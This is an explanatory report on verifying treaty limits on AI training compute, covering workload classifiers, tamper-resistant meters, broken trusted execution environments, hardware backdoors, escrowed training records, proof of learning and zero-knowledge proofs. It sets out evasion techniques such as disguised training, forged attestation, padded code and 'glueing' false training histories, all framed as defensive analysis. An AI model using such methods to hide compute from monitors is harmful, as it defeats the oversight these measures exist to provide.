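A *workload classifier* is a program that learns to identify jobs from measurements such as power, temperature and memory use. It could help B decide whether unexplained chip-hours look like training.

The 95% accuracy that Ansari reports for identifying AI training comes from an experiment in which classifiers distinguished between AI models. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, described 3,430 labelled AI training jobs that researchers had run on an MIT computing cluster, covering 26 variants of ten model families. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, then trained classifiers on seven measurements from each chip and achieved at least 95% accuracy at telling the models apart. They did not test whether a classifier could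 distinguish training from inference or from a weather simulation.

Nobody was trying to disguise those jobs either. The test may also have been easier than it looks. Weiss and colleagues split the data by chip record, so records from the same job on different chips could appear in both the classifier's training data and its test data.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* comes much closer to what a treaty would need. The June 2026 paper reports on 1,404 runs of training, inference and non-AI work on nine models of Nvidia chip, including 421 runs of disguised training. Its classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy overall. The hardest disguises came from an evader who knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked. When the classifier had not seen one of these disguises before, its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. It detected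 at least 99.6% of training spread across several chips, even with unfamiliar disguises.

The largest machines in the study had eight chips, so error rates for disguised workloads are still unmeasured on clusters of thousands of chips. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of permitted work. At that rate, if all 2,500 eight-chip servers in A's hall were answering customers' questions, it would flag about 75 of them as training.

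The classifier also used the chips' own readings, which the researchers assumed the operator could not falsify, so the result doesn't apply to a meter on the power cable. The researchers expect energy to remain a useful signal even if evaders learn to disguise other traces, because training takes about three times as much energy per token as inference. B could use that difference only if it knew how many tokens A's chips had processed, and A would have to prove that number by some other means.

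## Making the meters trustworthy to both sides

Any treaty meter would sit beside State A's chips in a building that A controls, so State B has to worry that A's engineers will open the meter and make it undercount. State A has to worry that a device with access to its chips' activity might leak secrets to B, and that a device on a data path could interfere with its work. Petrie and Aarne compare this kind of interference to Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. A hidden fault in the meter could cause unpredictable errors that slow A's research.

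### Seals, cameras and enclosures

A *tamper-evident* device shows afterwards that someone has opened it. Nuclear inspectors use seals and round-the-clock cameras for this, and Petrie and Aarne think both would be fairly simple to adapt, since data centres usually have cameras already. Some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but defeating the seals on a large share of a hall's chips unnoticed would be much harder than defeating one.

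A *tamper-responsive* device reacts while an attack is under way. Its enclosure might contain a mesh of fine conductors whose electrical resistance changes if someone cuts it, and a battery to keep the sensors running when the power is off. When the sensors detect a break-in, the device erases its keys. It can also destroy the chip, for instance by applying too high a voltage or, in one experimental idea, igniting a reactive material on the chip's surface. A cheaper design needs no battery. It derives the secret key from the electrical properties of the enclosure, so opening the enclosure destroys the key and the meter can no longer sign reports.

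Companies already sell tamper-responsive enclosures for small cryptographic processors. Four products, from IBM and Private Machines, hold the top rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, though researchers broke an older IBM model. AI chips are harder to enclose because each can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat. Air or liquid has to carry that heat out through the enclosure, and any opening gives an attacker a possible way in.

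Repairs are another difficulty. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected stops. At that rate, A's hall of 20,000 chips would have about 11 interruptions a day. If even a few required a technician to open an enclosure, A would have a regular excuse for broken seals. Designers could put spare chips inside each enclosure, or inspectors could attend the repairs. A single enclosure around a rack would be quicker to design than one around each chip, but it would need opening more often, and one break-in would expose every chip inside.

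Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today. They can't estimate the cost per chip, which determines whether a state could defeat thousands of them. O'Gara and colleagues also list protection against state-level attackers as an open problem.

### How strong an attacker to plan for

Ansari argues that calling hardware "tamper-proof" means little without saying who is attacking it, and proposes three levels:

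| Attacker | Likely approach | Aim of the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Company avoiding costs or reporting | altered firmware, disguised workloads, flaws in licence checks | make cheating cost more than compliance |
| Well-resourced non-state group | physical attacks on selected chips, using equipment that anyone can buy | make cheating cost more than compliance |
| State | laboratory attacks on individual chips, or backdoors added during design or manufacture | make sure that cheating leaves evidence |

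Existing techniques can in principle protect the meters against companies. Ansari is less sure that Petrie's security blocks would withstand non-state groups, because 40,000 transistors may leave too little room for the protections found in smartcards and payment terminals. A state with a specialised laboratory can defeat almost any individual chip. Ansari therefore recommends the standard that the International Atomic Energy Agency applies to nuclear material, which requires that cheating leave traces inspectors can find, not that it be impossible.

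The argument depends on scale, since a state can't economically alter thousands of chips one by one. Random inspection makes the case stronger. If A has tampered with a share f of its chips and B inspects n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

To do 10²⁶ FLOP in a year without the meters counting it, A would have to alter about 3,200 of its 20,000 chips, or 16%, even if those chips ran at peak speed. If B inspected 18 chips, it would have a 96% chance of finding an altered one. If inspectors recognised an altered chip only half the time, they would need to inspect about 36. But under the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, A would need to alter only 32 chips, and B would have to inspect about 1,900 to be 95% sure of finding one.

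How much deterrence this provides depends on what A stands to lose. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, borrows a model of "covert" adversaries from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A state that wants to cheat while appearing to comply will hold back if

p × L > G

where p is the chance of getting caught, L is the loss if caught and G is the gain from cheating. With a 96% chance of detection, the loss has to be only slightly larger than the gain. With a 40% chance, it has to be more than two and a half times as large.

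Cankaya also describes two complications. First, A can practise its attack in secret on copies of the equipment and use it only once it works reliably. Second, some anomalies are accidental, as when a cosmic ray flips a bit and makes two records disagree. Deterrence weakens if A can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if B treats every mismatch as a violation. The two states would have to test the system to learn what its false alarms look like, and agree in advance how to investigate anomalies.

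### When evidence comes too late

Evidence of tampering works well when B wants to check what A has already done and can wait for an inspection. A's hall takes about 145 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation, so monthly inspections would probably find broken seals before a forbidden run had finished. But the hall passes 10²⁴ FLOP in a day and a half, so a run of that size could finish between inspections.

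Promises about future use are harder to secure. Suppose A has agreed that its chips will not run without a licence, then decides to leave the agreement openly. It no longer cares whether B sees broken seals. Petrie and Aarne warn that such a state might put thousands of experts to work on a way to defeat the controls on every chip it owns. They conclude that to guarantee limits on future use, the enclosure must permanently disable the chip before an attacker can remove the controls. However, A may fear that someone will abuse any mechanism that can shut down its chips.

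Even if B only wants to verify past use, the meter should erase its key as soon as it detects a break-in. Otherwise, A could steal the key and use it to forge reports, and an inspector who found a broken seal in June would not know which of that meter's spring reports were genuine. The meter could also send B a regular "all OK" signal, and B would investigate any meter that went silent.

### The security record of trusted execution environments

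Researchers with physical access have repeatedly broken commercial trusted execution environments. In October 2025, a team led by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University reported extracting attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers. The team then ran AI workloads outside the protected environment while still passing Nvidia's attestation check, which is close to what A would want to do under a treaty. Nvidia's confidential mode relies on an Intel or AMD processor, so a weakness in that processor can undermine the AI chip's evidence too.

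Neither vendor promised a fix. Intel said the finding did not change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope (*TEE.fail*, 2025). AMD confirmed the result and, for the same reason, planned no mitigation (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described a newer attack that interfered with protected environments on Intel and AMD processors and forged attestation reports on Intel's. The attacker needs control of the server's software, brief physical access and a device that costs less than $200 to build, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). A data centre's owner already has the software control and physical access.

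Other attacks require no physical access. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two that expose data on AMD processors to whoever runs the host machine, and one also makes it possible to forge attestation reports. Earlier that year, researchers claimed that a malicious host could infer sensitive data from Intel's protected environments. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says that careful programming inside the environment can prevent this, while AMD's *TDXRay* classifies the techniques as known and out of scope. If B ran secret tests on A's servers, it would have to protect its questions from such leaks.

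Another weakness is that a customer can verify a genuine server and then unknowingly send data to a compromised one. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed this, as reported in SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection to the server, and none prevented the diversion.

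The vendors' position makes some sense for cloud computing, where the cloud company's guards keep most attackers away from the machines. But B can't rely on that protection, because A employs the guards. SecurityWeek reported that researchers who developed another attack in 2025 named rogue employees, data-centre technicians, law enforcement and supply-chain tampering as realistic threats. A government could direct all of these.

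B could still use today's protected environments as one source of evidence. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining them with tamper-evident seals, extra sensors and intelligence work while engineers develop hardware that both sides can trust more. But if a signed report were B's only evidence, A could defeat the check with methods university researchers have already demonstrated.

### What AI changes for attackers and defenders

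Software flaws are especially dangerous for a treaty because A could exploit them without opening any hardware. One flaw in the meters' firmware might work on all 20,000 chips and leave every seal intact, so random hardware inspections would not find it. Such flaws are common. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies.

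AI models that search code for flaws help both attackers and defenders. A could run them in private on a copy of the meter's software and keep any flaws they found secret. Defenders could run the same models before installing the meters, and publishing the code would let independent researchers search it too. Baker and colleagues add that AI could make *formal verification* less laborious. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or circuit does what its specification requires, which takes a lot of work for anything complex.

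Defenders probably gain most if the meter's code is small and rarely changes. Linux has millions of lines of code, while some open-source *hypervisors*, the programs that keep virtual machines separate, have only tens of thousands. Defenders can much more easily search the smaller program for flaws or prove it correct, and once they have, attackers have little new code to examine. Fixing flaws in the silicon itself would require replacing chips, which Baker and colleagues estimate would cost $120 billion for 4 million H100s.

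### Protecting the owner from the meter

State A needs to know that the meter cannot send state B more information than they agreed to share. Baker and colleagues propose that both states use the same simple, open-source device, perhaps one they design together. A could watch the devices being made, scan each one on arrival and take a random sample apart. A would also keep the meters off the internet, which prevents them from sending B data secretly and makes it harder for B to send them all a sabotage command.

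Limiting how much data the meters can send does a lot to protect A's model weights. If each of A's 20,000 meters sent one kilobyte a week, they would send about a gigabyte a year. At that rate, stealing the 810 gigabytes of weights in a 405-billion-parameter model would take nearly 800 years. But a few kilobytes could be enough to describe a valuable training technique, so A has to check the contents of the messages as well as their length.

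Inspectors are a risk to A too. In nuclear arms control, representatives of the host country accompany inspectors throughout a visit, and the same practice could work in a data centre. Cankaya suggests that A could also require that inspection teams include people from diverse backgrounds, who would watch one another.

The risk of sabotage depends on what the device can do. A power meter or a passive copy of network traffic gives B little opportunity to corrupt A's calculations. An interlock, which all of a chip's data must pass through, gives B much more. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an interlock could contain three processors from different manufacturers, all running the same instructions, and act on the majority's answer. A single compromised processor could then neither approve a violation nor stop the chip. If all three had to agree, any one manufacturer could halt A's work.

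### Two answers to untrusted chipmakers

B's government could order a chipmaker on its territory to add a backdoor to the chips it sells to A. A could order its own manufacturers to do the same, to make the meters undercount. Ansari considers such tampering a more serious threat than laboratory attacks, since one change during design or manufacture affects an entire production run. States may also help design the meters, and Petrie and Aarne warn that one of them could argue for an enclosure with a weakness only its own engineers know.

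Random sampling is easy in this case, because any chip from the run would contain the backdoor. The hard part is recognising it.

One answer is to design chips, or at least their security circuits, so that outsiders can audit them. Baker and colleagues describe how the two sides could check a finished chip:

1. The designer discloses the design to both states.
2. Inspectors pick chips at random, strip them layer by layer and photograph each layer with an electron microscope.
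3. They check that the images match the disclosed layout, and that the layout implements the disclosed circuit and nothing else.
4. Experts from both sides search the design itself for backdoors.

A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so inspectors might scan only the security module, and several laboratories could share the work. The states would also need to revoke the designer's firmware-signing keys, or the designer could later replace the audited software.

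Microscope inspection may miss some alterations. Researchers have built a backdoor without adding or moving any circuits, by changing the *doping*, the traces of other elements that give silicon its electrical properties. Cankaya calls such a change nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, citing work suggesting that targeted scans may detect even subtle analogue changes.

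Cankaya's own answer is to stop looking for a chip that both states can trust. Researchers in nuclear arms control tried for three decades to build shared electronic equipment and, by Cankaya's account, succeeded only with extremely simple chips. One review found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. In the proposed system, each state would trust only its own processors, and they would check each other:

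1. An optical splitter copies the traffic on one of A's network cables. B's device receives one copy and A keeps another.
2. B's device calculates a hash of the traffic, and A's computers do the same.
3. B's device sends its hash out through equipment that A controls. This equipment receives the light signal and sends a fresh one at a different time, which removes anything hidden in the timing or the light.
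4. Another splitter returns a copy of the outgoing message to B's device, which checks that A has not altered it.

If B's device put part of a model in its message, the message would not match A's hash. The device could still leak one bit of information at a time through deliberate faults, so the two sides would agree on a maximum number of faults. Both sides have to trust only simple optical parts, such as the splitter, which can be two glass fibres fused together. Inspectors can examine it under a microscope.

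Cankaya's system would work with existing AI chips and could, in principle, be built from parts already on the market. The working paper sets a target cost of less than 10% of the monitored hardware's price, and ideally less than 1%. Nobody has yet built the whole system. It would need constant physical guarding, because A could defeat it by running a cable around the splitter.

An auditable chip could count operations directly, whereas Cankaya's devices record only the traffic entering and leaving a group of servers. Cankaya's approach looks more attainable for two rivals that need an agreement soon, because they wouldn't have to wait for a new generation of chips or settle how much a microscope can reveal. B could then treat the count signed by A's existing chips as one more declaration and test it against the traffic that B's own devices had recorded.

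## Holding records in escrow and checking them later

B needs evidence of the underlying work to test the count that A's chips have signed, but B couldn't examine all of A's records even if A were willing to show them. In most proposals, A commits to its records by giving B hashes of them as the work happens. Weeks or months later, B picks some of the hashes at random, and A has to open the matching records for a check. When A made the records, it didn't know which ones B would pick.

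### Snapshots of a model in training

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, applied this pattern to AI chips. (Chinchilla is a language model.) A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers divide its weights among many chips, and each chip's portion changes with every training step. The design has four parts:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware briefly stops the work and hashes the weights in its memory. If A knew the times in advance, it could swap in other weights just beforehand.
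2. The firmware stores the hash where A cannot alter it, and A saves the weights themselves.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, A must produce a training history that leads to those weights.

Even a small portion of the weights can identify the run, because it has so many possible values that a different run would almost never produce the same ones.

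B needs to inspect only enough chips to find one that took part in a forbidden run. Snapshots from before the run reached the limit don't incriminate A, because A could have stopped there, so B is looking for chips that worked on the part beyond it. The chance that a randomly chosen chip did so and recorded it is

q = H ÷ (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−λm))

H is the compute used beyond the limit, a is the most FLOP a chip can do in a day, T is the number of days this part of the run took, and C is the number of chips A owns. The first factor is therefore the smallest share of A's chips that could have done the work. The second is the chance that a chip took at least one snapshot between inspections, if it takes λ snapshots a day on average and inspectors come every m days. To reach a detection probability of p, B has to inspect ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q) chips over the period.

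Suppose A's 20,000 chips take a snapshot every ten days on average, inspectors come monthly, and A does 10²⁶ FLOP of forbidden work over a year. The work takes at least 16% of the hall's chips, and 95% of those will have a snapshot, so q is about 15%. With 15 inspections in the year, B would have a 90% chance of catching the run. For 10²⁴ FLOP of forbidden work, B would need about 1,500 inspections to have the same chance.

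Shavit sets H equal to the limit, so these numbers apply to runs of at least twice the limit. Catching a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the limit is 10²⁶ would take about 30 inspections a year. Shavit estimates that about 230 inspectors could enforce a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP worldwide, assuming ten million chips. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

The firmware also has to recognise training jobs and find the weights in memory, the same unsolved problem workload certificates face. Shavit would therefore leave some chips out of the scheme at first. A also has to keep histories of its small runs, because a snapshot alone doesn't show how large a run was.

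### Testing a training history

A training history, which Shavit calls a transcript, contains the settings and random seed, the training data in order, and copies of the weights saved at intervals, called checkpoints. B can calculate the run's total compute from a genuine transcript, but checking the transcript by repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original.

*Proof of learning*, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, repeats only some segments. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, Wᵢ and Wᵢ₊ₖ, which are k training steps apart. It starts from Wᵢ, trains for k steps on the recorded data and gets its own version, W′ᵢ₊ₖ. It accepts the segment if the two results are close enough:

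‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε

The inventors wanted developers to be able to prove they owned a model, so they assumed a forger with only the finished weights and the unordered data. Other researchers have since defeated the original test. Under a treaty, the forger would be stronger, because A knows the true history and might use more compute to produce a false history than it used on the training run.

Baker and colleagues say B has to establish two things. The first is that the declared program leads to the declared result, which B can show by re-running segments. The second, which is much harder to show, is that A could not feasibly have produced such a declaration without doing the declared work. For instance, A could submit "training" code that merely overwrites the weights with stored values hidden in the data, and the re-run would still match perfectly.

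Several rules would make forgery harder. The starting weights could come from a public random-number generator and a short seed, so that A couldn't present one long run as several short ones. If A also had to commit to its settings and data order before training, it couldn't build a false history leading to a particular snapshot, because the snapshot wouldn't exist yet. Committing to the data in advance doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data during training.

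B could also test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it supposedly saw last, and whether the weights ever change abruptly. Baker and colleagues say that researchers have tried such tests only in limited experiments and that new attacks remain possible. B has an advantage because A has to commit to its transcript without knowing which tests B will run. Shavit suggests that verifiers keep some tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

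Padding is a danger even when the declared model is genuine. A could add useless calculations to the code it submits, leave them out when it trains, and use the spare chip-hours for a hidden run. B's compute accounting would appear to balance. Searching the code might reveal the padding, but Baker and colleagues consider it harder to detect than other ways of inflating a workload, such as declaring the same job twice.

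### Recording a data centre's traffic

Shavit's snapshots depend on firmware inside A's chips. To avoid this, Cankaya's working paper proposes network taps made from the optical splitters and hashing devices described earlier. Every link that crosses a boundary around a group of servers would have a tap.

The tap hashes everything in fixed batches, without knowing whether a batch contains part of a customer's question, a model file or a technician's login. B receives only the hashes. A keeps the data, or a way to regenerate it exactly, and writes a manifest stating which hashes belong to which job. Cankaya keeps the taps this simple, with no software to reprogram, so that they offer hackers almost nothing to attack. The complicated work takes place later, in a sealed auditing room inside A's data centre:

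1. B sends in the hashes it has chosen, over a link that carries signals in one direction only.
2. A supplies the data behind them, the manifest entries and the settings needed to repeat the work.
3. At least three separate computer systems check the data against the hashes. A trusts one of them, B another and a third party the third.
4. Each system re-runs the workload, compares the results and checks whether the work was allowed.
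5. The systems compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree.

The answer can be just a list of the hashes checked, unless some data looks suspicious, in which case it can identify that data by hash. The re-runs need fast AI chips, which neither state fully trusts, so a small secure device gives each chip the inputs but not the result A claimed. That way, a chip secretly controlled by A couldn't just return the claimed result.

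If A can't produce data that matches a hash, it has failed the challenge. If the data matches but the re-run gives a different result, the two sides investigate, because the cause may be a false claim, a wrong setting or a technical fault. They also investigate if the three systems disagree.

B can search old records with new software as long as A still has the data, so a cheater would have to anticipate tests that don't exist yet. The record also contains far more than a FLOP total, because Cankaya thinks a total alone would not be enough to stop covert AI development.

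Recording traffic works better for halls that run models for customers than for halls that train them. For customer work, the boundary can enclose a few hundred chips, and the questions and answers that cross it reveal much of what the chips are doing. In a training run, all 20,000 of A's chips may exchange data constantly. If the boundary encloses the whole cluster, little may cross it for months except checkpoints and logs. With a smaller boundary, the taps have to handle the very fast links between chips, probably by recording random samples. Engineers are still studying whether passive taps can work at those speeds, so a cap on training compute depends on the less developed part of the design.

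### How many records B has to open

The formula for finding tampered chips also works for intervals of recorded work. If a share f of the intervals is false and B checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false interval is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of the intervals are false, 300 checks will catch at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| Share of intervals that are false | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
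|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 26% |

The number of checks B needs depends on f, not on how many records A has, so 300 checks give B the same chance of catching a given f in ten halls as in one. But falsifying 1% of the records hides ten times as much work in ten halls as in one. A's hall does about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. To hide 10²⁶ FLOP there, A would have to falsify the records for 40% of equal intervals, and six checks would give B a 95% chance of noticing. To hide 10²⁴ FLOP, A would have to falsify only 0.4%, and B would need about 750 checks for the same chance.

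The formula assumes that A can't predict B's choices and that a check always detects a false interval. It also assumes that the list of intervals is complete, because sampling can't find work on a server that has no tap.

The biggest risk is that a cheat may need to falsify very few segments. Baker and colleagues describe "glueing" attacks, in which a cheat joins records of different workloads and presents them as one. Every segment is genuine except the one at the join. If a history has 10,000 segments and one is false, checking 300 at random has only a 3% chance of finding it. B would therefore need to run a test that takes little compute on every segment, such as a search for sudden jumps in the weights, as well as re-running a few segments in full.

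The length of an interval largely determines how much compute a check takes. Suppose each step of A's training run occupies all 20,000 chips for ten seconds. Re-running 300 steps would take about 17,000 chip-hours, so an auditing system with one rack of 72 similar chips could finish in about ten days. If the shortest interval B could check were an hour, 300 checks would take the same rack more than nine years.

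### Who keeps the data, and for how long

| Who keeps the records | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | secrets stay where they already are | the owner can destroy evidence, though not unnoticed |
| A neutral third party | neither state can destroy them alone | both states must trust the host, and one break-in could expose everything |
| Both states, at a jointly guarded site | each state can watch the other | expensive guarding, and either state might obstruct access |

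In both Shavit's and Cankaya's proposals, the owner keeps the data and B holds the hashes, so strictly speaking only the hashes are in escrow. The hashes are enough to reveal a later change to the data, but they can't be used to recover a deleted file.

These proposals use neutral or jointly guarded sites to check samples, not to store full archives. Shavit would use a cluster with no persistent storage or outside connection, which a trusted third party could run or both states could oversee. Baker and colleagues describe one possible form of joint guarding, in which B provides, guards and operates the computers in an inner room. A controls the space around it, where it can block cables and radio signals, search people on their way out and supervise the operators. The same arrangement could protect a full archive, but A would then be storing its most valuable secrets on B's equipment. A compromise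 would be to leave the archive with A and put an encrypted second copy in the jointly guarded site, with A holding the key. B could not read this copy, but its existence would prevent A from blaming a missing record on a broken disk.

**Customers' data.** Records of everyday use may include medical files or classified documents, and some AI companies promise certain customers that they'll store nothing. Baker and colleagues suggest exempting small customers, letting large ones keep their own logs, or deleting the data after a short period, "perhaps days", if checks find no discrepancies. B could also choose its sample from the hashes early, so that A has to store only that sample. But if A learns B's choices while the work is still running, it may adjust the work to suit them.

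Storing the records would add little to the cost of computing. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing a model's inputs and outputs for a month costs on the order of 0.01% as much as processing them, so storing them for a year would cost on the order of 0.1% as much. A tap also records other traffic, which Cankaya assumes is at most 100 times the volume of customers' requests and answers. At that upper limit, a month's storage would cost roughly 1% as much as the computing.

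**Training data and checkpoints.** A few days is too short a time to keep these. A's hall takes 145 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation, so B might not suspect anything until A had deleted the first months of evidence. The files are also larger. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) calculates that saving a 405-billion-parameter model's weights at each of the last 100 steps takes 81 terabytes. One copy a day for 145 days would take 117 terabytes. The training program's other saved values, which B also needs for a re-run, could multiply that total several times.

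A could hash the weights at every step but save only occasional checkpoints, and B could still check any step. When B picked a step, A would rerun the training from the last checkpoint before it to recreate the weights, and B could check them against the hash. This works only if repeating the training gives exactly the same weights.

Shavit compares refusing a check to refusing a financial audit, which is itself a sign of guilt. Cankaya similarly treats missing data as a failed challenge, since A could otherwise delete whatever would incriminate it. But honest operators can also lose files. If A accidentally lost 0.1% of its records, 300 checks would have a 26% chance of finding at least one missing. An agreement could require backups and count the chip-hours behind any missing record as possible hidden work. A small loss would then use up some of A's margin without counting as a breach.

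### When the same calculation gives a different answer

Chips round numbers, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. An AI chip adds millions of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions may depend on the chip, the software and how many requests it handles at once (the batch size). The differences start small, but if one leads a language model to pick a different word early on, the model may write a completely different answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of the same request, with no deliberate randomness, produced 80 different answers.

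Verifiers can either tolerate small differences, as Karvonen and colleagues do, or eliminate them. A model normally picks each token partly at random, so the provider and the verifier agree on the random seed. The verifier then feeds the finished text through its own copy of the model and checks which token the model would have picked at each point. This is faster than generating the text because the model can process all the tokens at once. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

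The method almost perfectly distinguished honest answers from those of a model compressed to 4-bit numbers, using only 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as slightly more randomness in the choice of tokens, were harder to detect with one of the models when honest answers could come from two types of chip. Some tolerance is probably acceptable for checking that a declared job took place, but A could use the tolerated differences to hide messages in its traffic or disguise changes to its software.

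Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tried to eliminate the differences. Repeated runs matched to the last bit, even on different chips, if the chip model, software, number format, division of work among chips and batch size stayed the same. The exceptions were certain programs for compressed AI models that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Of these conditions, only the batch size normally changes during operation, so A would have to log just one extra number each time it ran the model.

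*Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports a smaller result that fits this, from a different kind of model that turns text into lists of numbers. Repeated runs were identical, but changing the batch size shifted the results slightly.

The verifier may not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip and tested it on a complete pass through a model with 4 billion parameters. The program is a proof of concept that nobody has optimised for speed. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that imitating AI chips in this way takes around 10,000 times as much computation as the original calculation, so the method would suit only very small samples.

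Exact matching could also reveal hidden work. If A declared four requests in a batch and secretly added a fifth, the rounding of the other four might change. But some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size made no difference when the model was reading texts of more than about 4,000 tokens.

These experiments all used finished models. Training is harder to repeat because each step builds on the last and the chips constantly combine their results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report bit-exact training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, with a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2%. Larger models often need a different way of dividing each layer among chips, and making the data exchange for that method repeatable with current software reduced bandwidth by 64% to 89%. They propose custom software to avoid this loss but haven't built it. Different hardware may make repeatable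 training easier. Baker and colleagues note that Google trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure, using its own chips.

If exact repetition takes too many resources, B can accept a small difference between checkpoints. Baker and colleagues cite training experiments in which random hardware differences were small compared with the signs of cheating. Under this approach, A would have to store more checkpoints, because it could not recreate a missing one to match its hash.

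### Re-running the work or proving it mathematically

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. State A could run the calculation on its own machines and send state B a short proof, so the two would not need a shared auditing room. The difficulty is that the proof takes a long time to produce.

| System | What it has proved | Size of model | Time to produce the proof |
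|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | one use of a model | 81 million parameters | about 1 hour on 128 processor cores |
| zkLLM | one pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds on one A100 chip |
| VeriLoRA | one step of a limited form of fine-tuning | 13 billion | about 250 seconds on an A100 |

An A100 can run the 13-billion-parameter pass in about half a second, so zkLLM's proof takes well over a thousand times as long. zkLLM also needs 986 seconds of preparation. Karvonen and colleagues quote an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, which assumes a separate proof for every token. Cankaya gets a much lower figure by proving one pass over the finished text.

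Random sampling may already make this practical for customer work. Cankaya considers a company with 200,000 chips that uses 100 of them to produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof in a day succeeds, B can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. The calculation uses zkLLM's measured speed and a 13-billion-parameter model. Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many chips for the same assurance.

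Most current systems also reveal the model's architecture, which A would want to keep secret. They replace the chip's rounded arithmetic with exact calculations on whole numbers, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one the chip did.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a system for training that would avoid both. A would commit to its training program, data and starting weights, then publish hashes of intermediate results during training, while taps recorded the traffic between servers. When B chose a step, A would re-run it on its own chips and prove that randomly selected numbers were consistent with the program and the hashes. If an error affected at least 1% of the numbers in a calculation, checking 4,605 of them would almost certainly reveal it.

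Their design includes a compute cap. Each step's proof would carry a running total,

F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step(t)

and A could not produce a valid proof for a step that took the total above the agreed limit. B would see the total and the limit but not the model's architecture. The total covers only the declared run, so B would still need compute accounting to rule out a second one.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues project that the system would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model and that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. They also list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the backward pass of training, which they say nobody has done for a model with even a million parameters. They presumably mean proofs in the chips' own arithmetic, since VeriLoRA has proved a fine-tuning step in whole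 numbers. The design also doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or runs split between data centres, all of which today's leading developers use.

Re-running samples in a shared data centre needs no new mathematics and takes little more computation than the original work. But it needs a room that neither state can tamper with, where B's machines would handle A's weights and data. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter there, but adds that the room might hold only three racks, which A could guard far more closely than a whole data centre. For verifying a training cap in the next few years, re-running samples looks more realistic than zero-knowledge proofs. The proofs could be used first for samples of customer work, where A may be least willing to let B's machines handle the data.

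## Holding operating licences and decryption keys jointly

An *operating licence* could stop a forbidden run that is already under way, whereas records can only show State B what A's chips have already done. The licence is a signed, limited permission without which a chip slows down or stops. Once the chip has done its licensed amount of work, it needs new signatures before it can do more. An agreement could control finished models in a similar way, by keeping them encrypted until several parties release a key. Both arrangements would give foreign governments a say in how A uses its own hardware, which makes them much harder to accept than a meter.

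### One licence from request to expiry

In Petrie's off-switch design, each of the thousands of security blocks on a chip goes through the same cycle:

1. The block generates a random number, or nonce. The chip passes the nonces to A, which sends them to the signatories.
2. If the signatories agree to a renewal, they sign a licence for that nonce.
3. The block checks the signatures against public keys built into its circuits and adds a set amount to its allowance.
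4. The allowance runs down as the chip works, and at zero the block stops its part of the chip until another licence arrives.

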